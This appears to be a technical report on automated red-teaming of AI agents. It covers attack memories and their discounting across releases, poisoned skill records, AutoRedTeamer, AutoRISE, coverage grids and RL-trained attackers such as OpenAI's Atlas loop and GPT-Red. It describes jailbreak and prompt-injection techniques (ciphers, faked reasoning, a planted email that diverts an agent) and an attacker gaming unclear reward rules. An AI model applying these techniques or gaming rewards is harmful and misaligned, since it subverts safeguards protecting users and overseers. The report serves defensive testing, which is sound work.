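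The team then removed parts of the process for that same row. The success rate fell from 93.2% to 85.0% without the transcripts and to 87.5% without the crediting step. Removing the separate measurements of each tool lowered it the most, to 76.9%, slightly below the result with no skill.

This suggests that the most valuable part of the memory was a simple ranking of tools. The strongest single tool, which disguises a request by reversing its characters, succeeded in 91.8% of these 280 cases on its own. The full system succeeded in 93.2%, only four more cases. The skill added more where no tool was so dominant. On ASB with MiniMax-M2.5 in Codex, for example, it succeeded in 92.8% of cases, compared with 81.1% for the best tool.

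Another reason for caution is that the attacker was GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, while much stronger 2026 models wrote the skill. Taking away the skill therefore removed the stronger models' advice as well as the stored experience. A frontier attacker might gain less from the skill because it could work out more of the advice for itself.

The comparison with RedCodeAgent weakly supports the team's doubts about transcripts. On ASB, RedCodeAgent scored 76.4% against MiniMax-M2.5 and 90.7% against DeepSeek-V4-Flash, slightly less than RedEvoAgent's attacker scored without a skill. On AgentHarm with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it scored 37.5%, slightly more than the 34.3% for RedEvoAgent's attacker without a skill. Both scores were lower than the 47.7% from sending the requests unchanged. Some of the attack tools evidently made the requests look more suspicious, and the attacker did not learn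 from similar past cases to avoid those tools. But the two systems differ in more than their memories, so the comparison can't settle which form of memory is better.

Validation can also approve a bad revision. On AgentHarm with MiniMax-M2.5, a fourth-round change raised the validation score from 18.5% to 28.1%, while the test score fell from 28.8% to 20.8%. Zhang and colleagues think the new skill relied too heavily on repeating two tools that happened to suit the validation cases. With only 20 cases, the higher validation score could easily have been luck. The shop would need a larger and more varied validation set, and it should not reuse those cases in its final measurement of the attacker's performance.

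### When old successes go stale

A platform's memory describes attacks on versions that may no longer be in use. Results from DTap give an idea of how fast such records become outdated. Chen and colleagues developed its benchmark attacks against an agent running GPT-5.1, then replayed them unchanged on other agents. With the same agent software but GPT-5.2 as the model, 46.7% of attacks through planted text still worked, as did 58.8% of attacks in which the user was the attacker. With GPT-5.4, the figures were 40.0% and 51.0%. Some of the attacks may have succeeded by chance the first time, which could explain part of the drop. Still, many of the old attacks remained useful, whereas almost none of the agents complied when the team simply asked them to carry out the harmful goals.

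Suppose one of the shop's attacks succeeded 40 times in 100 tries on release 8 and has failed in all 10 tries on release 9. If the platform pools the results, the attack still looks strong:

(40 + 0) / (100 + 10) = 36%

If the platform gives each old try a tenth of the weight of a new one, the estimate is much lower:

(0.1 × 40 + 0) / (0.1 × 100 + 10) = 4 / 20 = 20%

The pooled figure of 36% is hard to believe, because an attack with that success rate would fail ten times in a row only about 1% of the time. At a true rate of 20%, ten straight failures would happen about 11% of the time, which is unusual but quite possible.

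The difference affects which attacks the platform runs. Suppose another attack has succeeded in 5 of 20 tries (25%) on release 9. A platform that pools its results and always runs the attack with the higher rate would keep choosing the stale attack until it had failed 61 times on the new release. With the discount, the platform already chooses the other attack. Ignoring the old trials completely would overcorrect, because the platform would then estimate the stale attack's success rate at 0% from only ten tries.

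The right weight for old results depends on how much the system has changed. A small correction to the shop's greeting should leave most of the old evidence valid, but a new model may make much of it worthless. The shop could re-run a random sample of stored attacks after each release and set the weight by how closely the new success rates match the old ones. It must keep separate counts for each release, because it can't reweight old results once they are merged into a single running total.

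### Proven attacks and little-tried ones

A platform that always chooses the attack with the best record will never show whether a rarely tried one is better. But if it uses most of its attempts on untested ideas, it will miss failures that it could easily have found.

DTap-Red uses an ε-greedy rule. With probability ε the attacker explores, and otherwise it uses what has worked best so far. Because ε shrinks over time, the attacker explores widely at first and relies more on past results later. If the shop set ε at 0.1, about 20 of its 200 attacks would be exploratory. If the shop switches to a new model when ε is almost zero, the attacks that used to work best may fail, and the platform will rarely try others. For this reason, ε should go up again after any large change.

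Other rules give little-tried attacks a bonus. GPTFuzzer chooses its seeds with a method from this family, and the simplest version of the idea is

score = success rate + √(2 ln N / n)

where N is the total number of tries so far and n is the number for the attack in question. Suppose the platform has made 200 tries in all. An attack with 40 successes in 100 tries scores 0.40 + 0.33 = 0.73. An attack with one success in ten scores 0.10 + 1.03 = 1.13, so the platform tries that one next. If it keeps succeeding only a tenth of the time, its bonus shrinks, and after about 18 more tries the proven attack is back in front.

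Thompson sampling, the random-draw rule in Microsoft Research's CART system, achieves a similar balance and works well with discounting old trials. If the platform counts 100 old tries as ten, its estimate of the attack's success rate becomes less certain, and its draws spread about twice as widely. The attack no longer ranks first, but the platform still tries it occasionally and would detect it if the attack began to work again.

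### Old knowledge against a fresh start

It seems obvious that an experienced attacker should beat one that starts from nothing, but experiments on simulated robots and cars show that it may not. Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Transfer Learning for Efficient Iterative Safety Validation*, trained programs called adversaries to make an automated system fail. They then changed the system and measured how much the old adversaries helped in attacking the new one. They did this in four settings:

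- **An improving agent on a grid.** The agent walked towards a goal while the adversary tried to collide with it. The adversary faced ten saved versions of the agent, each better than the last.
- **Different agents on a grid.** The agents were equally competent, but each had its own layout of walls and rewards.
- **An improving car.** The adversary controlled a pedestrian and looked for likely ways to cause a collision. The car's blind spot narrowed from 30 degrees to 6 over ten versions.
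- **Different cars.** Nine cars had blind spots of various widths and directions, which Corso and Kochenderfer chose to make the old solutions as hard to reuse as possible.

They compared each experienced adversary with one trained from scratch, using three measures. Jumpstart is the experienced adversary's lead before any new training. Final performance is the difference between the best results the two reach. Steps to threshold is the amount of training the experienced adversary needs to get close to the fresh one's best result.

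The simplest way to reuse an adversary was fine-tuning, which meant training the previous one a little further on the new system. In all four settings, fine-tuned adversaries started out clearly ahead of those trained from scratch, but they ended up behind in every setting except the one with the improving car, where the two finished about level. This is a case of negative transfer, where knowledge from an old task makes performance on a new one worse. The method may be partly responsible, because Corso and Kochenderfer retrained only the last layer of each network, which they suggest limited how much it could learn. Retraining the whole network might have worked better.

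A more successful method kept all the old adversaries, trained a new one from scratch beside them, and learned how far to trust each in any given situation:

Q(s) = w₀(s) Q_fresh(s) + w₁(s) Q₁(s) + … + w_k(s) Q_k(s)

Here s is the current situation, such as the positions and speeds of the car and the pedestrian. Each Q estimates how useful each move would be to the adversary, and the weights w add up to 1. Suppose an old adversary values stepping into the road at 0.8 and the fresh one values it at 0.2. If the old one has a weight of 0.75, the combined value is 0.65. Where the old blind spot no longer exists, training can shift the weight to the fresh adversary.

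This combination also had a jumpstart, and it generally performed better by the end than an adversary trained from scratch. It cut training by as much as half for the improving grid agent, and in some cases by more than 90% for the improving car. For the different grid agents, however, the basic version needed more training than starting from scratch. Corso and Kochenderfer fixed this by letting the program learn how to translate each old solution to the new setting, so that a method for attacking from the left could become a method for attacking from above. The adversary then needed less training than a fresh one on many of the tasks, and in the best case only about half as much.

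These were small simulations, and a language-model attacker doesn't learn in the same way. RedEvoAgent provides more recent evidence on the benefit of a head start. A skill it developed against MiniMax-M2.5 in Claude Code raised the success rate against the same model in Codex from 80.8% to 90.5%, without further revision. A skill developed in Codex reached 92.8%, so the transferred skill achieved about four fifths of that gain. However, the target model stayed the same, and transferring a skill to a different model would be a harder test.

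The shop can check for negative transfer by borrowing the idea of a fresh adversary. It could assign 160 of its 200 attacks to the attacker with memory and 40 to the same attacker without it, on similar test cases. If the attacker without memory did better over several releases, the old records would be making the other attacker less effective. If the two found different failures, the shop would have reason to keep both.

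### False and poisoned records

Some records are wrong from the start because the judge made a mistake. Suppose the shop runs 1,000 attacks, of which 20 really work, and the judge wrongly counts 3% of the other 980 as successes. The memory then holds about 49 successes, of which about 29 are false. A memory that keeps only successes, as RedCodeAgent's does, doesn't record later failures, so the attacker may keep copying methods that don't work. Tracking success rates gradually corrects these errors, because each later failure lowers a useless attack's rate.

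The opposite mistake can last longer, which is another reason to keep exploring. If the judge misses an attack's only success, the attack gets a poor score and the platform seldom tries it again.

The shop can keep out most false successes by repeating each attack before storing it and checking the outcome in a different way, such as in the refund log. Using the same judge again is less useful because it will probably misjudge the same output again.

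Somebody could also plant a false record. Transcripts may contain text from web pages, emails and the target itself, and a model that reads them to write attack strategies could pick up instructions hidden in that text. *SkillJack* (Ying, Wu et al., 2026) tested this danger in agents that turn past experience into reusable skills. A judge flagged 98.5% of the poisoned transcripts as malicious, but only 11.4% of the skills that one system derived from them. Deleting the transcripts did not solve the problem. Across 25 tasks, the system selected harmful skills ten times before the deletion and eight times after it. This test was small, used a single model and did not carry out any harmful actions.

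Those agents were not red-teaming platforms, but AutoDAN-Turbo and RedEvoAgent also turn records of past attacks into written advice. A validation check like RedEvoAgent's might not catch a poisoned line in that advice. For example, an instruction for the attacker to leave customers' addresses alone might hardly change the score if few validation cases involved addresses. Ying and colleagues recommend linking every skill to the records it came from. A team that finds a bad record can then also withdraw the advice derived from it and rebuild that advice from the remaining records.

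## Finding new attack patterns and adding them to the suite

An attack memory can only reuse methods that somebody has already tried, so a platform also needs new ones. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes how NIST's US AI Safety Institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI) measured in January 2025 how much difference new attacks can make.

The tests targeted an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and came from AgentDojo, a public framework for checking whether hidden instructions can divert an agent from an office, travel, messaging or banking task. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red teamers from the institute and its British counterpart then used some of the office tasks to write new attacks for this model, and tested them on office tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81%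 of the time, and the new attacks also worked in the other three settings. The model is now out of date, but both tests used the same agent, so the increase came entirely from the attacks.

CAISI also measured the effect of repeated tries in a separate test on five harmful tasks. The average success rate rose from 57% with one try to 80% with 25. If every attack had a 57% chance of success on each independent try, 25 tries would almost never all fail. The 20% that still failed must therefore be mostly cases in which the attack rarely or never works, and in those cases switching to a different attack is more useful than repeating the same one.

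### Where new patterns come from

Research papers are the easiest source to automate. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one model plans an attack from the text of a paper, a second writes the code, and a third checks the code line by line against the plan. The system took an average of 28 minutes per attack. Engineers doing this work by hand often finish weeks or months after publication. Across 30 attacks, the reproduced success rates differed from the published ones by an average of 5.7 percentage points. But papers contain only what researchers choose to publish, and they mostly use standard lists of harmful requests. Fang and colleagues accepted only papers with results on one of two such lists, and neither list covers application-specific rules such as an online shop's refund limits.

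Attacks found in real use are at least ones that somebody thought worth trying. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that site owners, contributors and outside attackers can all plant instructions in web pages. To see what they plant, Google scanned Common Crawl, an archive with monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages, and published the results in April 2026. A program searched for typical phrases, Gemini judged whether the suspicious text belonged on the page, and people checked what remained. A naive search turned up mostly articles about prompt injection. The real injections were largely pranks, business promotion and requests that AI systems stay away. The few malicious ones were crude, but their number rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

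This kind of scan misses unusual wording and most social media. It also misses private channels such as emails and delivery notes, which matter more to the shop. The shop's own logs cover those channels, but only for attacks that somebody noticed.

Jailbreaks from public chat logs have a similar weakness. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) analyzed 2.2 million conversations with pre-2025 models in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*. By measures such as vocabulary and predictability, the jailbreaks were hardly more complex than ordinary chats. The researchers take this as a sign that human ingenuity limits how complex jailbreaks get, but the result may partly reflect how they defined a jailbreak. A conversation counted as a successful jailbreak only if software rated both the user's and the model's messages as toxic, so a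 polite request for dangerous instructions, or one written in code, would count as normal. Either way, a platform that collects jailbreaks from chat logs should expect simple ones.

Public competitions attract more skilled attackers. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes them as particularly valuable for testing models that already resist known attacks. In the 2025 competition that Dziemian and colleagues analyzed, the 44 sampled attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A team that can add only a few attacks from a competition should therefore start with those that beat the strongest models.

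The rules of a competition also limit which attacks it can find. Contestants in this one saw the conversation in advance, knew which action they had to provoke, and had a single turn to do it. The results therefore include no attacks that build up over several messages, and they don't show whether an outsider could have learned enough to write the successful attacks. A handful of people can also dominate the results. Of the five families of attack that worked across models and scenarios with only small changes, four were each the work of a single person.

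The last source is machine search, in which AI agents invent the attacks. In early 2026, *Claudini* gave coding agents more than 30 published attack algorithms and asked for better ones. These algorithms need access to a model's weights, so they suit open models. Against an open safety filter from OpenAI, the best agent-written algorithm succeeded on 80% of 40 unseen requests, compared with 47.5% for the best published one. Most of the improvement came from recombining and tuning existing methods, and new ideas were rare. Without the published algorithms, the agents did much worse. *Claudini* tentatively attributes this more to the experimental set-up than to a limit of the agents, and newer models may need the published algorithms less. For now, though, machine search seems to work best when the other sources keep supplying it with attacks.

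### AutoRedTeamer's proposer, step by step

AutoRedTeamer, whose three memories guide its choice of attacks, has a separate agent that adds new attacks to the library. Zhou and colleagues describe a process with six steps:

1. **Query papers.** The agent starts from the papers behind its existing attacks and searches the academic database Semantic Scholar for related work from the past year.
2. **Score novelty.** It scores each paper on how new the method is, how much it differs from attacks already in the library, and how well it reportedly works.
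3. **Propose attacks.** From the highest-scoring papers, it picks methods that need no access to the target's internals. It also combines ideas from several papers into attacks of its own. Each proposal states the weakness, the reason the attack should work and a plan for testing it.
4. **Write the code.** A model turns the proposal into a Python class with the same interface as every other attack, so that the platform can run it or combine it with others.
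5. **Validate.** The agent tries the attack on a subset of HarmBench, the collection of harmful requests. It checks whether the target complies and whether the altered request still makes sense.
6. **Revise or admit.** If the ASR is below 30%, the agent fixes errors or improves the design. An attack that passes enters the library along with its first results.

The library started with four attacks designed by people, and the agent added eight. Many of the additions were established techniques, such as rewriting a request in the past tense. Zhou and colleagues call two of the eight novel. One hides the request behind obscure cultural references, and the other turns it into a logic puzzle.

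To test whether the additions helped, the team ran the system on Llama-3.1-70B with different attack libraries. The ASR was 0.75 with only the human attacks, 0.78 with only the proposed attacks, and 0.82 with both. (The text gives 0.86 for both in one place, but the tables give 0.82.) On the main comparison's 240 requests, the three-point difference between human and proposed attacks would be about seven cases, which could easily be chance. The seven-point gain from adding the proposed attacks to the human ones is more convincing but still modest.

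The cultural-reference attack succeeded 48% of the time by itself and the past-tense attack 31%, compared with 63% for the best human-written jailbreak. The new attacks were mostly weaker, so they probably improved the combined results by working on different requests or together with older attacks. These results are for a 2024 model and are now dated.

### What a success threshold does to rare but serious attacks

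A threshold keeps broken code out of the library. It can also keep out attacks that seldom work but would do great damage. Suppose one new attack talks the shop's agent into an undeserved $20 voucher in 60% of tries, and another makes it send out the entire customer list in 1% of tries. If the shop puts the cost of that leak at $500,000, the expected loss per try is:

Voucher: 0.60 × $20 = $12

Customer list: 0.01 × $500,000 = $5,000

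With a 30% threshold, the voucher attack would enter the suite and the other would go back for revision. But an outsider who tried the second attack 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting the list. CAISI tested five tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom, and similarly warns against ignoring data theft just because its success rate was low.

Averaging success rates across risk categories also penalizes specialized attacks. An attack that always works in one category and never in nine others scores only 10% on a balanced validation set. AutoRedTeamer's agent might then try to make the attack more general, when filing it by risk, as DTap-Red does, would be more useful.

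A fixed threshold becomes stricter as target models improve. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the competition attempts into 27 strategies. The most successful, faking the model's own reasoning, worked 4.3% of the time, so a 30% threshold would have rejected all 27. The comparison is a little unfair because many of those attempts were early drafts, but a threshold that made sense for Llama-3.1-70B clearly needs to change for a 2026 model.

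Fang and colleagues avoid the problem by testing whether their code reproduces the paper's results. They run it under the paper's conditions and call for a deeper repair only if its success rate falls more than 10 points short of the published one. This is fairer to weak attacks, but an attack with a published rate of 5% can't fall 10 points short, so a copy that never works would pass. For serious harms, the shop would do better to ignore the rate and admit any attack that it can make succeed again.

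### AutoRISE: rewriting the attack program itself

AutoRedTeamer adds attacks to a program whose basic workings stay the same. Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026), in *AUTORISE*, let a coding agent rewrite the attack program. The agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, edits one Python file that contains the prompt templates, the mix of techniques and the rules for choosing targets. A test program that the agent can't edit then runs the file for five minutes against several models. Three judge models from different companies vote on each result. The agent reads the results, forms a hypothesis about what helped or hurt, and makes another edit. An edit survives only if it raises this score:

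S = 0.60 × success + 0.10 × diversity + 0.10 × novelty + 0.10 × category coverage + 0.10 × target coverage

Success is the share of attempts that at least two judges count as harmful. Diversity is the average difference in meaning between the attack prompts, measured from their vectors. Novelty is the share of prompts that don't closely resemble any from the previous three rounds. Category coverage is the share of harm categories with at least three successes, and target coverage is the share of target models with at least one success.

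An invented example shows the effect of the weights. Program A succeeds 80% of the time with near-copies of one attack. Its diversity is 0.2 and its novelty 0.1, and it covers three of eight categories and two of four targets. Program B succeeds 65% of the time, with a diversity of 0.5, a novelty of 0.9 and full coverage:

A: 0.48 + 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.0375 + 0.05 ≈ 0.60

B: 0.39 + 0.05 + 0.09 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.73

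The agent would keep B, although A succeeds more often.

Gautam and colleagues tested whether the freedom to rewrite the program helps the agent. They ran three versions of the agent against GPT-4.1 for 30 rounds each. The first could change only numbers, such as how often to use each technique, the second could also add new prompt templates, and the third could change anything in the file. Their average success rates over the last 13 rounds were 46%, 64% and 79%. The best single rounds of the second and third versions were much closer, at 83% and 85%, so the main benefit of full freedom was that the agent kept succeeding after new templates had stopped helping. It did so partly by writing code that merged several techniques into one prompt and chose a different disguise for each kind of harm. The comparison used only one target, and the advantage might differ against a stronger one.

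The team then ran the unrestricted agent twice and turned the successful attacks into two sets of 200 prompts. The standard set came from 36 rounds against four mid-level models, and the frontier set came from 150 rounds against GPT-5.4 and o4-mini. The table compares both sets with JBDistill-Bench, the strongest of eight existing collections on average, on five models the agent had not attacked during the search.

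| Target | JBDistill-Bench | AutoRISE standard | AutoRISE frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 37.0% | 88.0% | 43.5% |
| Phi-4-mini | 41.6% | 65.0% | 41.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 24.6% | 23.0% | 40.5% |
| Grok 4 | 10.6% | 21.0% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.2% | 3.0% | 8.5% |
| Average | 23.0% | 40.0% | 35.7% |

Much of the standard set's 17-point lead comes from GPT-4.1-mini, and the agent had practiced on GPT-4.1, a close relative. Without that model, the standard set averages 28.0% and JBDistill-Bench averages 19.5%, which halves the lead. The frontier set is more impressive because its average hardly changes, at 33.8%. Attacks that the agent developed against strong models carried over well to other companies' models, much as the competition attacks did. The two runs together cost $116 and took about 15 hours, so a team could afford to repeat the search for each major release.

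The agent came to rely on very few techniques, even though variety and coverage made up 40% of the score. In the frontier run, the original techniques worked only 1% to 2% of the time. The agent then built two others, one that teaches the target a cipher and another that fills the prompt with harmless examples before the real request. These two produced 97% of the run's jailbreaks. The diversity and novelty terms compare the meaning of the prompts, so two prompts about different subjects can score as very different even when they use the same technique. It is unclear how much of the two techniques the agent invented, since its instructions included a list of attack techniques and hints for frontier models.

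### Coverage as a grid of risk and attack style

A team can check whether a platform has tried different tricks by sorting its attacks into a grid of risks and styles. The idea comes from *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024), which adapted an evolutionary search method called MAP-Elites. Its grid had ten risk categories, such as fraud or self-harm, and ten attack styles, such as role play or misspellings. Each of the 100 cells held the best prompt so far for that combination.

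In each round, the system took a prompt from one cell and chose another cell to improve, favoring cells with weak prompts. A language model rewrote the prompt to fit the second cell's risk and then its style. If the result differed enough from the original, the system sent it to the target. A judge compared the target's answer with its answer to the second cell's current prompt, and the system kept the prompt that had produced the more harmful answer. This worked better than starting each prompt from scratch or improving each cell separately, because a prompt that worked for one risk was often a good starting point for another.

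After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts worked on the small Llama 2 and Llama 3 models of the time, and 98% worked on Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. Those scores are now out of date, but because each cell held exactly one prompt, a 92% success rate also meant that about 92 of the 100 cells contained a working attack. A later version, *RainbowPlus* (2025), keeps several prompts per cell, as most platforms do, so its success rate doesn't show how many cells contain a working attack.

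Here is an invented grid for the shop. Each entry gives the number of successes and tries, and a dash means the platform never tried that combination.

| Risk | False authority | Hidden instruction | Gradual persuasion | Disguised text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund above $100 | 84 of 100 | 36 of 50 | 0 of 10 | – |
| Address disclosed | 0 of 20 | – | – | – |
| Parcel redirected | – | 0 of 20 | – | – |

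The platform ran 200 attacks and 120 succeeded, for an ASR of 60%. Despite the high success rate, the testing was narrow. Only two of the 12 cells contain a success and seven are empty, so the shop has learned a lot about refunds but almost nothing about parcels.

Suppose the platform instead makes 16 tries in every cell and gets 48 successes across nine cells. The ASR falls to 25%, while coverage rises from two cells to nine. The other three cells may still be vulnerable, because 16 failures don't rule out an attack that works only occasionally. The grid should therefore show the number of tries in each cell and clearly distinguish untested cells from those where every try failed.

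The same thing happens in real tests. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AutoPI*, cite results from another red-teaming system, ASPIRE. A search that stuck to proven methods had an ASR of 45.5% and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities. A search that only explored had a lower ASR, 40.0%, but found 81. The appendix to *ASPIRE* (2026) also measures how evenly the failures are spread. One of its measures is the chance that two failures drawn at random belong to different categories. In the shop's first grid, 70% of the successes are in one cell and 30% in another, so the figure is

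1 − (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.42

For successes spread evenly over nine cells, it would be 0.89.

Grids can guide the search as well as describe it. Damianakis and Psounis had a model write a prompt injection for each of 132 techniques in a published classification and rework the ones that failed. The classification sorts these techniques into 34 broader groups. Against the open model Qwen3.6-35B, their system found a working attack for over 90% of the groups, while no rival exceeded 65%. This measure favored their system, since the same classification guided the attacks and scored the coverage. One rival covered fewer groups but succeeded in more scenarios overall.

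A test of Gemini 3.8 Flash shows why testing with a general attacker isn't enough. The model held out in 60% of scenarios against an adaptive attacker with 150 attempts, but in only 36% when the attacker was restricted to one technique, faking the structure of a conversation. The general attacker could have used that technique too, but evidently didn't use it enough.

A grid can fill quickly. *AutoRedClaw* (2026), which tests agents that run on a user's computer, crosses nine risks with 12 strategies to make 108 cells. Its first 500 successful attacks filled more than 95 cells for attacks that start from the agent's internal state and more than 65 for attacks through outside content.

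The main limit of a grid is that somebody has to choose the rows and columns in advance, so even a full grid gives no information about a style that isn't on it. The shop should keep an "other" row and column and have a person read the attacks that collect there. If several share a mechanism, the shop should add a column for them.

### What to check before admitting a new attack

Each new attack pattern makes every later run more expensive, and a bad one distorts the results. The testing team should therefore ask four questions before adding a pattern to the suite.

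1. **Can the shop reproduce it?** The platform should run the attack again on the same version and count only the new tries. When Gautam and colleagues replayed the prompts in their frontier set, individual prompts worked again only about 29% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 43% on o4-mini, although the overall success rates were stable. For a serious harm, the platform should therefore make many tries: 60 would give an attack with a 5% success rate a 95% chance of working at least once more. If it never does, the shop can put it on a waiting list and try it on the next release.

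2. **Could a real attacker do it?** An attack that uses the private name of an internal tool needs some explanation of how an outsider would learn it. Many attacks from competitions and research assume a well-informed attacker, and *Claudini*'s algorithms assume access to the model's weights. The shop needn't throw these away, but it should record the access that each requires and report them separately from attacks that any customer could carry out.

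3. **Does it add anything?** Comparing vectors finds near-duplicates, but it doesn't show whether a new attack breaks anything that the old ones don't. A useful check for that is union coverage, which *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) defines as the share of test prompts that at least one variant of an attack can break. The shop can apply the same idea to its whole library. Suppose the library already breaks 60 of 100 cases. A new attack that breaks 50 of those same 60 adds nothing, while one that breaks only eight cases, five of them new, raises coverage to 65%. An attack that adds no new cases may still deserve a place if it works by a different mechanism, because a fix for the old attack might not stop it.

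4. **Did the judge get it right?** Gautam and colleagues first used a published scoring guide that tended to count any discussion of a harmful topic as a success. On one set of 100 human-labeled examples, only 46% of the successes it reported were real. A guide that asked whether the answer would actually help someone do harm raised this to 83%. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) has experts check a sample of the reported failures to estimate how many are false. For a new attack pattern, a person should read at least the first few successes before the platform builds more tests on it.

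## Training an attacker model against successive versions

Most of the attackers described so far store information from past attempts outside the model, in records, written advice or code. A developer with enough computing power can instead train the attacker model itself, so that past attempts change how it writes every later attack. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes an attack, receives a score called a reward, and becomes more likely to write attacks like those that scored well.

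### How past attempts improve the attacker

Suppose the online shop trains an attacker to obtain refunds above $100. The attacker writes eight messages, the platform runs each one against the customer-service agent, and the refund log shows that two of them worked. A success earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0. A common training method called GRPO then compares each attack with the others in its group:

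advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Here the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. Training adjusts the attacker's weights to make the text of successful attacks more likely and that of failures less likely. The attacker then writes new messages, and the cycle repeats many times on different tasks.

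Training changes the attacker model itself, whereas a stored library only gives it old examples to read. Through training, the attacker can pick up general habits, such as working out why the target refused before rewriting a message, and use them where no stored record fits. But mistakes in training are harder to undo. Testers can delete a false record from a library, but if a faulty judge has rewarded useless attacks during training, they may have to go back to an earlier copy of the attacker and train it again.

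Training is also hard to start against a strong target. If all eight attacks in a group fail, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing. An attacker that succeeds 1% of the time would fail all eight tries in about 92% of groups. *CoER* (2026), which trains an attacker and a defending model together, addresses this by first training the attacker to imitate a library of successful attacks written by two other models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Seed2.0. Each example includes the early attempts and later revisions, so the attacker also learns to revise.

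*Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) addresses a related problem. If the defender learned faster than the attacker, the attacker would soon have no successes to learn from. The attacker therefore trains in stages before the two start training together.

### The Atlas loop

ChatGPT Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can read pages, click and type on the user's behalf. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) describes how a trained attacker model found a new class of prompt injection, which led to a security update.

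The attacker drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the browser agent as if it had come across the injection and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses this record to revise the injection and can repeat the simulation several times before it commits to a final version.

OpenAI chose reinforcement learning partly because it can handle delayed rewards. A harmful task such as a bank transfer may take the agent many steps, and whether the attack worked is clear only at the end. Some of the attacks OpenAI's attacker found steered the agent through tens or hundreds of steps. OpenAI also says the attacker used strategies that had not appeared in human red teaming or outside reports.

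In one example, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead.

OpenAI then trained the agent against the new attacks, concentrating on those that still worked, and gave the retrained model to all Atlas users. It also used the records of successful attacks to improve protections outside the model, including monitoring and the safety instructions in the agent's context. It can feed new techniques it sees outsiders using into the same loop. OpenAI published no attack success rates from before and after the update, so it is unclear how much safer Atlas became.

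### What GPT-Red can see and change

In July 2026, OpenAI presented GPT-Red, which applies this approach to many kinds of agent and trains the targets, called defenders, at the same time. OpenAI started from GPT-5.5, then its best model, and used roughly as much computing power as it uses for reinforcement learning on a production GPT-5 model. It calls this the largest published safety training run of its kind.

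GPT-Red works under a threat model, a statement of what the attacker can see and change. For prompt injections hidden in outside content, it can alter one tool response or a small set of unprivileged files. It could rewrite a search result, for instance, but not the search tool or the file that holds a user's standing instructions. In the shop, it could rewrite a delivery note but not the refund rules.

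The attacker model usually receives the user's latest message and the original text that its attack will replace. It can also query the defender a limited number of times. Sometimes it receives the defender's whole transcript, and often the probability the defender gave to each token (a word or part of a word) of its output.

Most outsiders would have less information than this, so an attack that GPT-Red finds may be hard, though not necessarily impossible, for them to discover. One of GPT-Red's best-known attacks imitates the target's own reasoning. According to MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026), an unconnected team came up with a very similar attack at around the same time, as part of a winning entry in an OpenAI hackathon.

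### Querying the defender

GPT-Red has two tools: a terminal for writing files and running code, and `defender_model` for trying out attacks. It writes a draft attack to a file and passes the file's location to `defender_model`. The system inserts the draft at the agreed place, runs the defender and returns the results, including feedback from judge models. GPT-Red can then edit the file and try again.

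OpenAI measured how much it helps an attacker model to revise its attacks after seeing each result, compared with writing a series of independent attacks. It used a model that had not been trained to attack, without the usual tendency to refuse harmful requests. With the same number of queries, revising worked better, and its advantage grew as the number of queries increased.

The terminal also lets GPT-Red run small experiments. In one transcript, it wrote a script that tried five versions of an attack five times each. Four versions worked every time and the fifth worked once. In another transcript, it found a secret PIN by repeatedly narrowing down the possible numbers.

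### Self-play in seven steps

Training a model against opponents that are also learning is called self-play. Each round of GPT-Red's training has seven steps:

1. **Set the scene.** The system picks a conversation, a set of files and a defender.
2. **Choose a place and a goal.** It picks where the attack will go, such as the body of an email, and what the attack should achieve, such as sending a password to an outside address. It also gives GPT-Red whatever information the threat model allows.
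3. **Let the attacker experiment.** GPT-Red tries drafts on the defender and submits a final attack. The system discards the practice runs.
4. **Check the attack.** An attack that breaks the rules earns a reward of zero.
5. **Run the real trial.** The system inserts the final attack and restarts the defender from that point.
6. **Compute the rewards.** The system checks whether the attack achieved its goal and whether the defender completed its original task.
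7. **Update both models.** Reinforcement learning adjusts the attacker and the defender.

Step 6 matters because a defender could resist every injection by ignoring all outside content. If the shop's agent never read delivery notes, no hidden instruction in them could mislead it, but it also couldn't tell a customer where the parcel was. The defender therefore has to finish the job as well as ignore the attack.

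The rewards differ by type of attack. For many direct prompt injections, a program can check the result. In one task, the defender must never reveal a PIN. The attacker earns the reward if the defender reveals it, and otherwise the defender earns it. For jailbreaks, the reward is based on a scoring guide that measures how close the defender's answer comes to the most harmful answer possible. The attacker is rewarded for raising this score and the defender for lowering it.

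The check in step 4 is meant to stop GPT-Red from earning rewards by cheating. Programs and language models look for violations, such as an attack that is too long or doesn't fit the format of the tool response it replaces. For jailbreaks, OpenAI also rejects conversations that no real user would plausibly have, and attacks that only ask for a translation of forbidden information they already contain, because the answer would give the user nothing new.

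The checks don't remove every trick, and OpenAI's attackers often exploited unclear rules in the direct-injection tasks. In one case, the instructions banned Unicode symbols and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which made the program report a violation. A human reader would probably call that a flaw in the test. A model trained on many such cases might learn to avoid Chinese.

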